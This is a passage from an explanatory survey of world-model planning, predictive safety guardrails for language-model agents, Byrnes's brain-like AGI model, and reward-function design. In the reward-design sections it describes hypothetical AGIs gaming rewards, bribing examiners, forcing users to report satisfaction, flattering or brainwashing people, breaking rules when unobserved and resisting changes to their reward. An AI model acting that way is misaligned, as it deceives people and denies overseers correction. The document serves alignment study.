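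Much like a critic, the adapter estimates how much of the task remains. It also weakens the original appeal of the design. The frozen distance was the wrong measure for this task, but its meaning was stable, whereas the corrected distance depends on a network trained on a particular set of runs. On room layouts that were not in its training data, the adapter put 85.8 percent of pairs of positions in the right order, up from 71.9 percent.

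### Larger world models with the same objective

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), the most direct successor to V-JEPA 2-AC, uses a much larger world model, but its planner still minimizes the distance between the predicted state and the goal picture's state. The researchers trained world models of up to 8 billion weights on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They used a newer frozen encoder after finding that larger world models did not improve predictably with the one from V-JEPA 2. Planning now takes several seconds on multiple graphics cards.

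This time the user supplied only a picture of the finished task. On a real arm, the largest model succeeded in 67 percent of grasps, 50 percent of lifts and 27 percent of pick-and-place attempts. V-JEPA 2-AC did far better at pick-and-place, perhaps largely because it was also given subgoal pictures, although the tests differed in other ways too. π0.5, a policy that takes written instructions, succeeded in 53 percent of pick-and-place attempts but only 5 percent of grasps and no lifts.

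In simulation, Zholus and colleagues had the arm push an object and then return to its own starting position. The start and goal pictures differ only in the object's position, so an arm that does nothing already matches most of the goal picture. Only models trained with at least about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations succeeded. Scale helps the planner find actions that a weaker model would miss, but it doesn't change the objective.

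Another follow-up, *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026), lets the system produce its own subgoals. The encoder and the basic world model stay frozen while training continues in the levels above them, which supply the subgoals. The user doesn't have to take extra photographs, but the planner's intermediate targets now come from a learned component.

AMI Labs may go further than these papers, but it has revealed little. Michael Rabbat, its vice president of world models and a co-author of *V-JEPA 2*, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and did not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

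### Missing hazards and underestimated ones

None of the planners above has a term for danger, so they don't test LeCun's guardrail objectives. Such a test would have to separate prediction from evaluation. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, treats these as different stages because an agent can cause harm by predicting the wrong future or by choosing badly among futures it predicted correctly.

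Suppose the greenhouse robot is about to leave its hose across a path. If its cost function has no term for people tripping, even a perfect prediction of the gardener's fall will not raise the plan's cost, so more training data would not help. Now suppose the cost function assigns 50 points to a fall and the real chance of one is 40 percent, but the world model estimates 2 percent. The robot calculates an expected cost of 1 instead of 20, so it leaves the hose there to save 5 points of effort. Here the objective is fine, and a better world model would solve the problem.

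Search tends to pick out such underestimates, as it does a critic's errors. Wang and colleagues also point out that a latent state can contain everything needed to predict reward but not the information needed to tell a safe action from an unsafe one. With a frozen encoder, neither remedy would then work, because a programmer could add a term for tripping but would still have no way to detect the hose.

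Some agents have a separate safety cost. One is SafeDreamer, which the survey lists among defenses at the evaluation stage. But the objective of the picture-matching planners omits any hazard that leaves no trace in the final image, and improving the world model does not change this.

### Tests of guardrails at planning time

The most detailed recent evidence on predictive guardrails comes from language-model agents, whose world model is a language model that describes in words what an action would lead to. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the world model predicts the immediate and long-term effects of each action a computer-using agent proposes, and lists the safety policies the action would violate. A fixed rule turns that list into a risk score, and the agent has to reconsider if every option scores too high. In one example, an agent gets a program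 running by changing the computer's main Python installation, which later breaks other software. Chen and colleagues report safety rates above 97.6 percent on two benchmarks.

A high final score does not show whether the predictions produced it, so Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared three arrangements in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. The agent received no predictions in the first and could consult them as advice in the second. In the third, a check based on the predictions could block an action and send it back for revision. They tested four language models on digital workflows and simulated household tasks. The workflow figures below are safety scores out of 100, and the household figures are the percentage of runs that completed the task and were confirmed safe.

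| Model | Workflows: none | Advice | Veto | Household: none | Advice | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

The veto improved safety for every model in the workflows, by about 3 to 10 points. In the household tasks, it helped only Gemini, and GLM lost 7 points. Advice had no consistent effect in either setting. The veto also used about six times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) in the workflows and three times as many in the household tasks. GLM's task completion in the workflows fell from 85.7 to 77.3 with the veto.

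Some of the smaller differences may be noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the predictions in the household tasks, yet its score under "advice" was 5.5 points lower than with no predictions. The content of the predictions cannot have caused that drop, so other gaps of this size in the household results are weak evidence. The workflow gains from the veto are more convincing because they appear in all four models.

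To find the reasons, Zhao and colleagues tested seven models as predictors. They found that a model could have high overall accuracy while missing many of the risky cases, since most actions are safe and easy to label. Predictions also got worse further into the future. Underestimating hazards in this way matters most for delayed harms, which are the reason for using a predictive guardrail.

The researchers also corrupted the predictions in five ways before the agents saw them, and some of the safety gains remained. Being stopped and made to reconsider may help an agent even when the stated reason is wrong. When the researchers instead gave the agents predictions verified in a sandbox, the agents still committed violations later in the task.

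A language model can read a warning and ignore it, but a planner of LeCun's kind would automatically add the predicted cost to the plan's total. That total would still be too low wherever the world model missed a risk. The veto in these experiments also used safety policies that people had already written in words, which a language model could read. LeCun's planner would lack that advantage, because a guardrail that scores latent states needs someone to turn "don't leave the hose where people walk" into a function of several hundred thousand numbers.

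## Byrnes's brain-like AGI and its hardwired steering system

Byrnes's model of the brain suggests a way around the greenhouse hose problem. Programmers would write a crude detector for the harm itself, such as a circuit that responds to a thud followed by a cry, instead of defining the hazard in terms of a latent state. Another part would then learn which of the robot's thoughts tend to come shortly before that signal. Byrnes thinks brains work this way because genes have to specify an animal's drives before its brain has learned any concepts.

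Byrnes published the model in 2022 as an online series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, and revised it in January 2026. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do everything people can do, including founding a company and running it for years without help. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, which would do this with learning algorithms similar to the brain's.

### The two subsystems

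Byrnes divides the brain into parts that "learn from scratch" and parts that don't. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 2. "Learning from scratch" in the brain* defines the first group as parts whose output is no more useful to the animal than random output until they have learned something during its lifetime. A neural network with random weights and an empty flash drive both fit this definition.

| | Learning subsystem | Steering subsystem |
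|---|---|---|
| Main areas | Cortex, including the hippocampus and part of the amygdala; extended striatum, including the caudate, putamen, nucleus accumbens and another part of the amygdala; cerebellum | Hypothalamus and brainstem, with smaller areas such as the habenula and parts of the pallidum |
| Share of human brain volume | More than 90% | Less than 10% |
| Where it processes vision | Visual cortex | Superior colliculus |
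| Where it processes taste | Gustatory cortex | Gustatory nucleus of the medulla |

Genes specify the learning subsystem's learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns. The steering subsystem also changes slightly over a lifetime, but in simpler ways. In mice, for example, winning fights changes a hypothalamic circuit in a way that makes the animal more aggressive. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program, where a stored number changes but the rule for using it does not.

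*Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems* argues that an engineer would also want the duplicate senses in the table, though they may look wasteful. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands overhead, because a bird may be diving at it. Its genes can wire a simple shape detector in the brainstem directly to a circuit for running. They can't wire that circuit to the bird neurons in the visual cortex, because learning determines which neurons, if any, come to represent birds. The greenhouse programmers had the same trouble with $z_{17}$, because its meaning depended on training.

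The steering subsystem gets inputs with stable meanings from a separate set of senses, but none of these inputs represents debt, popularity or soy sauce. People still care about all three, so in Byrnes's model the hardwired circuits must connect to learned concepts in some way.

### From a short-term predictor to a thought assessor

The basic component is a circuit that learns to anticipate a signal by a fraction of a second. The example in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor* is a golfer who keeps getting hit in the face just after someone shouts "Fore!" and who learns to flinch at the shout. The predictor, whose output triggers the flinch, receives many context signals from elsewhere in the brain and a supervisor signal that indicates the blow. It strengthens its connections from the context signals that tend to be active about 0.3 seconds before the blow.

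The context can include learned concepts such as "I'm playing golf", even though the circuit that signals the blow has no access to them. The supervisor signal also contains more information than a reward because it specifies what the output should have been. The predictor can therefore correct itself without trying alternatives, but only after the golfer has been hit at least once.

To predict further ahead, Byrnes lets the predictor's output help determine its own supervisor signal. The most important signal of this kind is valence, the brain's overall estimate of whether the current thought is good or bad. When the steering subsystem has direct evidence, such as a sweet taste, it sets the valence itself, which Byrnes calls an override. Otherwise it copies the predictor's guess. As an equation, the valence at time $t$ is

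$$S_t = \begin{cases} R_t & \text{if the steering subsystem has direct evidence} \\ \hat v_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R_t$ is the value that the hardwired circuits compute and $\hat v_t$ is the learned guess. The correction to the earlier guess is then

$$S_t - \hat v_{t-0.3}$$

with time in seconds. If nothing changes and no override arrives, the correction is zero. An override of 8 after a guess of 2 gives a correction of +6. If the person's thoughts change and the guess rises from 2 to 4, the circuit counts the later guess as better informed and moves the earlier one up. Over time, the predictor learns to output the expected value of the next override, even if that is many minutes away.

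This circuit estimates only the next override, whereas the critics described earlier estimate a discounted sum of all future rewards. Byrnes doesn't think much depends on the difference, but he argues that his version fits experience better, since people don't remember a stubbed toe that hurt for 40 seconds as twice as bad as one that hurt for 20.

Byrnes places the predictors he calls thought assessors mainly in the extended striatum. A brain may have hundreds or thousands of them. One predicts valence, and others predict signals such as salivation, goosebumps or crying. When the cortex produces a thought, the assessors turn it into a list of predicted signals, which Byrnes calls a scorecard. The steering subsystem combines the scorecard with readings from its own senses to compute the thought's valence. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and can start moving muscles, and if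 it is negative, the thought fades and the cortex produces another.

In Byrnes's model, a person often compares plans by thinking of them one at a time, such as going to the gym and then going to a café instead. V-JEPA 2-AC, by contrast, scored candidate actions in large batches. The hardwired circuits never have to interpret "gym" or "café", because the scorecard contains the same kinds of signal whatever the thought is about.

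### From a sugar detector to a plan to visit a bakery

Byrnes illustrates the model with his own desire for another slice of Swedish princess cake. In a simpler version, Maya has just moved to a new town and buys her first cinnamon bun. The valences in this table are made up.

| Moment | Thought in the cortex | Assessor's guess | What the steering subsystem computes | Correction to the assessor |
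|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, bun near mouth | "I'm about to eat this bun" | 2 | No taste yet, so it copies the 2 | None |
| First bite | "I'm eating this bun" | 2 | Sugar on the tongue and an empty stomach, so it overrides with 8 | +6 for thoughts of eating a bun |
| Next Saturday, at home | "I'll answer some email" | 1 | No taste, so it copies the 1 | None |
| A moment later | "That bun was good" | 2 | Copies the 2, and the thought persists | None, because learning pauses when the subject changes |
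| Soon after | "I could walk to the bakery" | 4 | Copies the 4 | +2 for the previous thought |
| Leaving home | "I'm on my way to the bakery" | 5 | Copies the 5 | +1 for the previous thought |
| First bite of the second bun | "I'm eating this bun" | 7 | Sugar again, so it overrides with 8 | +1 |

At the first bite, signals from Maya's tongue go to both her cortex and her medulla. Hardwired circuits in the medulla respond to sugar and to her body's need for food. They can't represent a bun, but they contribute to the value of 8 that trains her valuation of eating one. The valence assessor receives that value along with signals from the cortex, where the neurons for "eating a cinnamon bun" are active. It strengthens its connections from those neurons, which closes most of the gap, so the same thought gets a 7 the following week.

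The walk takes 20 minutes, or 4,000 time steps of 0.3 seconds. If value could spread back only one time step per bun, Maya would need thousands of buns before the walk seemed worthwhile. Byrnes solves this by proposing that the concept "getting a bun" stays active from her front door to the first bite. Once that concept has a high value, every part of the trip that activates it gains value too.

The learning pause prevents a different mistake. Without it, answering email would gain value just because Maya happened to think of a bun next.

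The rise from 2 to 4 to 5 is the least developed part of the model, and Byrnes says he has no rigorous account of it. He suggests that, since early childhood, daydreams about good things have often come before plans, and plans have often come before the good things. The assessor learns this general pattern once and applies it to anything new that turns out to be good, giving more value to thoughts that are closer to action.

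Byrnes used to say that these thoughts activate the concept more strongly. A reader pointed out that vividly imagining a cake probably activates "eating cake" more than looking up a cash machine does, although looking up the cash machine is more likely to lead to cake. In the 2026 revision, he says only that some signals in the cortex must distinguish plans from fantasies, and that the assessor can learn to use them. *Social agency*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the example, arguing that people learn from others to associate thinking about food with ordering a cake, and that this involves no planning with a world model.

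The other assessors let the steering subsystem intervene before Maya acts. Suppose she has a stomach bug on the second Saturday. The thought of walking to the bakery still gets a valence guess of 4, but another assessor predicts that the walk will lead to eating. The steering subsystem detects her nausea directly, combines it with that prediction, and overrides the 4 with a negative value.

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes uses this mechanism to explain an experiment on rats. The rats had learned that a cue came before a squirt of water they disliked, which was as salty as the Dead Sea. After researchers depleted the rats of salt, the rats approached the cue eagerly, although the water had never tasted good to them. On Byrnes's account, an assessor predicted a salty taste, and the steering subsystem responded to that prediction according to the body's new need for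 salt.

In the other experiment, however, rats acted as if they did not know that sugar water was especially satisfying when they were thirsty, unless they had already drunk some in that state. Byrnes suggests that the taste assessors affect a rat's decisions only a few seconds ahead, so longer plans depend on valence, which has to come from experience. The model can accommodate both results, but he fitted it to them after the fact.

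### What Maya wants

Maya now wants a bun. Her plans score well when they activate her concept of something sweet from a particular shop, and she can want the bun without knowing that she has a medulla.

Suppose a pharmacy sells a pill that triggers Maya's sugar circuits as strongly as a bun does. An agent that wanted reward itself would choose the pill as soon as it understood how the pill worked. Maya can understand this and still not want the pill, because she has never taken one and her assessor has never received the correction that would follow. If she tries one, the override will correct her assessor, and she may well want another. She probably also wants pleasure to some extent, as well as buns, because she has a concept of pleasure and pleasure has often come just before an override.

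Byrnes thinks it makes evolutionary sense that people can't directly adjust their own thought assessors. If they could, they might assign a high value to whatever was easiest, a form of what AI researchers call wireheading. This makes wireheading less likely, but the pill shows that it's still possible.

The sugar detector also doesn't determine exactly what Maya will come to want. At her first bite, the baker was telling a joke and a song was playing, and the correction strengthens connections from those concepts too. Later visits can separate the causes only if the bun, the baker and the song don't always occur together. Someone else with an identical sugar detector could end up going to the bakery mainly for the company. This weakens one attraction of the reward function slot, because a programmer could read all the code in it and still not know what the agent wants. The same would be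 true of code that rewarded sympathy or approval.

Corrections keep the hardwired part partly in control. If the bakery cuts the sugar and the next bite produces an override of only 3, the correction is 3 − 7 = −4, and Maya's interest in buns falls. This works as long as the assessor keeps learning, but an AGI's designers might at some point want the corrections to stop.

### Evidence for the split

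The newest argument comes from counting kinds of neuron. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, compare the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with the number of cell types there, which researchers tell apart by the genes that are active in each cell. They describe the relationship as a power law:

$$\text{cell types} \propto (\text{neurons})^{a}$$

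The exponent $a$ is well below 1 in the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and above 1 in the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum. For hypothetical values of $a$, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many cell types if $a$ were 0.2, and about 16 times as many if $a$ were 1.2.

Chen and Macosko's explanation is that learning areas grow by copying a few standard units, much as engineers add weights to a neural network, while steering areas grow by adding specialized cells for particular jobs. Swallowing, for example, requires a circuit in the medulla to activate dozens of muscles in the right order while keeping food out of the airway. The cortex can learn about something new, such as cinnamon buns, without a new kind of cell. Growth by copying would also help explain how the human line's cortex doubled in size, compared with the chimpanzee's, in only six million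 years.

The cell counts come from published atlases of the mouse brain, but Chen and Macosko's interpretation of them is not independent support for Byrnes, whom they thank for inspiring the idea and helping with the writing. The counts also fit a rival view, in which genes store innate knowledge in the connections among a few types of cortical neuron. The cortex would then have few cell types without having to learn everything from scratch.

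Evidence from newborns bears more directly on that question. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control a baby's eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. Infant rats without a cortex appear to suckle normally. But it is hard to find behavior that learning could not have influenced. Byrnes points out that a three-month-old has already been awake for about 4 million seconds, and that some learning may happen in the womb.

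Byrnes also cites the wiring of the cerebellum as evidence for learning from scratch. The adult human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which appear to mix their inputs partly at random. The human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, or under a fifth of a bit per granule cell, so it can't specify each of their connections. Any circuit that uses the mixed signals would have to learn what they mean. This supports learning from scratch in the cerebellum and other areas with similar mixing, but extending the argument to the whole cortex depends on his view that all of the cortex runs much the same algorithm.

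For the steering system, Chen and Macosko list experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch or nausea. In people, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has produced despair, shame and extreme generosity. There is less evidence for thought assessors. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to separate compartments of a learning center. Asterisk presents this as a sign that a brain can train many assessors in parallel. The finding fits the model, but it doesn't show that the human striatum contains one assessor for crying and another for goosebumps.

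### The objection from newborn opossums

Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides hold that evolution built specialized abilities into the cortex. Other researchers compare evolution to pretraining and say the cortex begins life more like a trained network than a randomly initialized one.

A commenter on Byrnes's post about predictors pointed to Virginia opossums, which are born after 11 to 13 days of gestation, climb into their mother's pouch and find one of her 13 teats, often in competition with eight or so siblings. The commenter doubted that newborns could learn to do this in time, or that a simple brainstem reflex could account for it. Perhaps the learning circuits start with useful settings and improve from there.

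Byrnes replied that the brainstem may be enough. He suggested that a newborn could follow a smell as it gets stronger and turn at random when it hits something. He thought he could write a short program that would do as well. He also said that useful starting settings would make "learning from scratch" wrong but change little else, because what any neuron ends up meaning would still depend on learning.

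That reply is convincing for concepts like "bakery", which no genome could specify in advance, but less so for faces or voices. If evolution can give some cortical neurons a reliable meaning from birth, hardwired circuits could connect to them directly, and some human drives might not depend on thought assessors. Engineers who copied only the mechanism Byrnes describes would then miss part of how the brain's goals work.

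### Hawkins's neocortex without drives

Jeff Hawkins, cofounder of the brain-research company Numenta, has a similar two-part model of the brain but draws the opposite conclusion about the danger of brain-like AI. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that the neocortex learns a model of the world but has no goals of its own, and that greed and the urge to survive come from what he calls the old brain. Byrnes paraphrases the argument, a little unkindly by his own admission, as a claim that a copy of the neocortex would be as harmless as a map on a table, so people have little to fear from Hawkins's attempt to build one.

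Byrnes accepts that a world model has no goals. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC supports this, since its world model moved nothing until someone supplied a goal photograph. He objects that nobody plans to build only a world model. A useful machine has to choose between actions, and it can't do so on predictive accuracy alone. If a person predicts that they will sing and then sings, the prediction was correct, but it would have been just as correct if they had predicted dancing and danced. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* gives the example of MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and Atari games by planning with a learned model. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever.

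Hawkins seems to agree that a working machine needs more than a neocortex. One reader's notes on his book *A Thousand Brains* list an equivalent of the old brain among the machine's requirements, because intelligence alone has no goals. Little of the argument for safety then remains, because it covers the neocortex but not the complete machine.

Byrnes also finds a contradiction in the book. Hawkins describes "we" as a model in the neocortex that hopes for a better future, which the old brain might ruin. But if the neocortex has no goals, it can't prefer one future to another. Byrnes thinks hopes for justice and friendship also begin in the steering subsystem. He notes that researchers have found cell groups for both parenting and aggression in the rodent hypothalamus. Leaving out the old brain's drives would therefore remove kindness along with greed.

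Byrnes expects developers to design their own drives for an AGI. Besides curiosity, it may need a tendency to pay attention to human speech, at least early in training, and he thinks both could be fairly easy to write. Social instincts are harder to reproduce and unnecessary for intelligence, so he expects developers to leave them until later. Meanwhile, a company might reward its AGI for increasing a bank balance. Byrnes thinks this would work well at first, until the AGI became capable enough to borrow the money or hack the bank. He also lists a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants as a possibility, but notes that no one knows how to implement it.

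## Whether a hand-written reward function can produce human values

People are the best evidence that a fixed reward function can make a learner kind. Byrnes argues that hardwired brain circuits reward and punish everyone from birth, and that most people who grow up with these circuits come to care about at least some others. Programmers who knew what the circuits compute could try to write something similar into an AGI's reward function.

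A reward for kindness is harder to hardwire than a reward for eating sugar. Maya's tongue detects sugar, but no sense organ sends her brainstem a signal that the baker is sad. Her cortex represents his sadness only as a learned pattern, which hardwired circuits can't identify in advance. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

### Sympathy and approval from one circuit

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes a solution. The basic idea is that a brain learns a predictor that recognizes its own feelings, then applies the same predictor to other people.

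Suppose Maya walks into the bakery and sees the baker wince over a burned hand. Innate detectors in her brainstem respond to his face and voice and switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" (member of the same species) flag. A learned predictor can also switch the flag on when she is only thinking about him at home.

All Maya's life, another predictor has been learning to estimate her own pleasure or displeasure from the feelings her cortex represents. It learns only while she is paying attention to her own body. The flag turns her attention away from her body for a fraction of a second, so her cortex represents a feeling it associates with the baker. The predictor stops learning but keeps running, and its output indicates displeasure. Because the flag is on, the steering subsystem treats that output as the baker's displeasure and makes the moment unpleasant for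 Maya.

Two more signals set the direction and strength of this reaction. One runs from enemy to friend, and the other is arousal, which tracks how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes describes the circuit in words and diagrams, but a rough formula for the reward while the flag is on would be

$$R_{\text{social}} = a \cdot f \cdot \hat p$$

where $\hat p$ is the other person's apparent pleasure, $f$ is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and $a$ is arousal. If the baker's pain gives $\hat p = -4$, and Maya likes him ($f = 0.5$) and is fairly alert ($a = 2$), her reward is −4. If she hated him ($f = -0.5$), it would be +4, and she would enjoy watching him suffer. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes names the friendly version sympathy reward.

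The same circuit also produces what Byrnes calls approval reward. Suppose the baker looks up and meets Maya's eyes. Eye contact triggers her innate detectors strongly, and at that moment he is almost certainly thinking about her. If he looks pleased, he is probably pleased with her. After many such moments, she learns to want people to like and admire her, in addition to wanting them to feel good in general. Byrnes thinks the balance between these two desires depends on when a person's circuit tends to activate. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly notices people in the distance would end up with a strong need for approval and less compassion.

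Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, but he calls his specific examples of social instincts "much more new and speculative". Nobody has found the flag in a brain. He guesses that it is in the hypothalamus, and suggests looking for it by tracing where the brainstem's face detectors send their signals. He cites experiments in which rats freed only the trapped companions they were friendly toward. He concedes that rats may find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, which would not require this circuit.

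### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Approval reward differs from nearly every reward function in machine learning because it can respond to what the agent is thinking. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes shows why this matters. A reward function can only punish the lies it detects, so a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying.

Byrnes gives a similar example in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, in which someone secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He expects the robot to learn a desire to be noticed following the rules, and expects it to break them when nobody is looking. But Maya can feel bad about a lie that nobody will discover, because imagining the baker's disappointment activates the circuit. Byrnes thinks people imagine how they look to others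 thousands of times a day, and that this is where pride comes from.

*Reward Function Design* describes the predictors behind such rewards as a rudimentary form of interpretability, the practice of working out what a neural network represents. Fear of spiders is a simpler example. The genome can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for a spider that someone knows is behind them. If the detector were the only source of distress, closing one's eyes would end it. The distress continues because a predictor has learned to associate the idea of a spider with the detector's signal. The fixed code therefore depends on a learned component for its most important input.

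Byrnes wants researchers to build a field around such questions. AlphaZero is a program that learned board games by playing against itself, and he points out that reversing the signs in its reward function would train it to lose as skillfully as it now wins. But he says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about how to maximize it.

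### What an AGI version would need

In July 2026, Byrnes set out three ingredients for giving an AGI these drives, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

| Ingredient | Options he considers | What nobody has yet |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts of human emotions, labeled so that the reward code can use them | Give the AGI similar emotions of its own; find the concepts in a network that has watched many people; write them by hand | A detailed model of human emotions |
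| Use of those concepts whenever the AGI notices or thinks about a person | Detectors for faces and speech, plus a reward for paying attention to people | A working copy of the brain's attention mechanism |
| Sympathy and approval reward triggered by the resulting thoughts | Video of people for sympathy; conversations with people for approval | The right strength for each reward |

He leans toward finding the emotion concepts inside a trained network. Writing them by hand would probably fail, because a concept like sadness gets its meaning from many sights, sounds and situations that the AGI has to learn about. But if the network keeps learning, the pattern labeled "sad" could come to represent something else, just as the greenhouse robot's $z_{17}$ switched from representing green leaves to representing bright lamps.

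The face and speech detectors are the easy part because adequate ones already exist. Video could teach an AGI sympathy but not approval, because the people on screen aren't reacting to it. To learn approval, it would have to talk with people who could judge it. Developers could use a video classifier to choose whose approval counts, though a capable agent might learn to fool the classifier. Byrnes sees no plausible alternative to copying the brain for the second and third ingredients, and says he has no great plan for controlling an AGI's motivations.

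### Three ways the drives could go wrong

The AGI might care about the wrong things. It could be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria if its detectors miss too much, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if they respond too easily. Sympathy reward also gives the AGI a reason to stop thinking of a victim as a person, because the victim's pain then stops being unpleasant to it. Byrnes thinks people often shut out suffering for this reason.

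Even if an AGI sympathized with the right beings, sympathy reward alone would favor whatever produces the most pleasure. Byrnes's example is an AGI that straps everyone to tables and gives them heroin. Approval reward should oppose that plan, because people would hate it and the AGI would not be proud of it. But he worries that the desire for bliss could slowly lead the AGI to shift social norms until people accepted the plan. He argues that very strong sympathy reward would lead to forced bliss and very weak sympathy reward would do nothing, so some setting in between should let both drives matter. This makes a balance plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that any balance is safe, and nobody knows where to set it.

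An AGI could also win approval by deceit. It might flatter people or, with enough power, brainwash them into admiring it. Byrnes suspects that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because listeners react immediately. He also considers whether human honesty depends on some chance of getting caught, which a vastly more powerful AGI might not face. But he points out that people can take pride in how they would look to a cartoon character, whom nobody can manipulate.

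Byrnes concludes that pride of this kind could survive a large imbalance of power, but only if the AGI acquires it in the right way. He tentatively prefers an AGI that hates being confused and delights in understanding things. Such an AGI might come to admire people who seek and share the truth, then take pride in doing the same. He admits that this looks convoluted and that he is unsure how the mechanism works in people.

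### Silver and Sutton's measured rewards

David Silver and Richard Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) proposes building rewards from measurements of the world. They object to training an agent on experts' judgments of its proposals, because the agent then can't discover better ideas that the experts wouldn't recognize as good. For example, the reward for a cake recipe could come from people who ate the cake and reported how it tasted, rather than from an expert who rated the recipe in advance.

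One proposal is to make the reward function a neural network so that users can choose the goal. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken into a reward. The agent optimizes these measurements. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and a slower process uses this feedback to adjust how the network combines the measurements, with the aim of increasing the user's satisfaction.

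This approach deliberately gives up a fixed objective. Silver and Sutton see that as a safety advantage, because signs of human concern could change a paperclip-making agent's reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Byrnes's reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (April 2025), criticizes both levels. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts results in a Spanish exam, the agent could bribe the examiner. If the upper level depends on the user's satisfaction, the agent could force the user to report satisfaction. The upper level might be able to adjust the weights on 100 measurements, but Byrnes argues that a clever way of choosing the weights doesn't help if every combination would make a powerful agent dangerous.

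Byrnes supports his claim that every option is dangerous with examples and an offer to find the flaw in any reward function that someone writes down, but these don't prove it. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people could correct the agent. Silver and Sutton's paperclip example assumes that the agent will let people change its reward, and Byrnes doubts that an agent able to foresee the change would allow it. Limiting the agent to goals for the next hour would reduce the danger, but it would also rule out the long-term planning that both sides think advanced AI will need.

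### A task that no simple reward can express

Sutton also proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that this fails for some very simple tasks if the reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

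Suppose the greenhouse robot always alternates between two beds. At each bed it uses either tap water ($a$) or rainwater ($b$). The gardener is running an experiment and wants the same water on both beds, but doesn't mind which kind. The state records only which bed the robot is at.

Write $(x, y)$ for the policy that uses water $x$ on bed 1 and $y$ on bed 2. The acceptable policies are $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$, and the unacceptable ones are $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$. The choice of water doesn't affect the robot's route, so every policy visits each bed at the same times. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the total discounted weights of those visits, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards at each bed, then a policy's return is

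$$G(x,y) = d_1\, r_1(x) + d_2\, r_2(y)$$

Adding the returns of the two acceptable policies gives

$$G(a,a) + G(b,b) = d_1[r_1(a) + r_1(b)] + d_2[r_2(a) + r_2(b)] = G(a,b) + G(b,a)$$

If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. But the two sides are always equal, so no Markov reward can express the gardener's wish. Letting the reward depend on the next state doesn't help, because the next state is always the other bed.

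Abel and colleagues prove the same result for the opposite case, in which the agent has to take a different action in each state. They also mention the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a general reason for such failures. Under a Markov reward, any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is also optimal. If $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$ are both optimal, then so is $(a,b)$.

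Tasks that no Markov reward function can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, and in almost every environment they found some sets that no Markov reward function could express. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to make an objective permanent before knowing where the agent will operate.

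### Adding memory

The gardener's task becomes easy if the state also includes the water used last time, because the programmer can then give a reward of 1 when the robot uses the same water again and 0 when it switches. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each acceptable policy earns $0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 9$, and each unacceptable policy earns 0. The reward is still Markov in this larger state, but the proof no longer applies because the reward at one bed now depends on what the robot did at the other.

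Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a Markov reward is enough. They start from preferences between possible histories, including gambles over them, and prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions. Four are the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty:

- Completeness requires a verdict on every pair of options, though the verdict can be indifference.
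- Transitivity rules out preferences that run in circles.
- Independence means that mixing the same third option into both choices, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity means that some gamble between the best and worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one.

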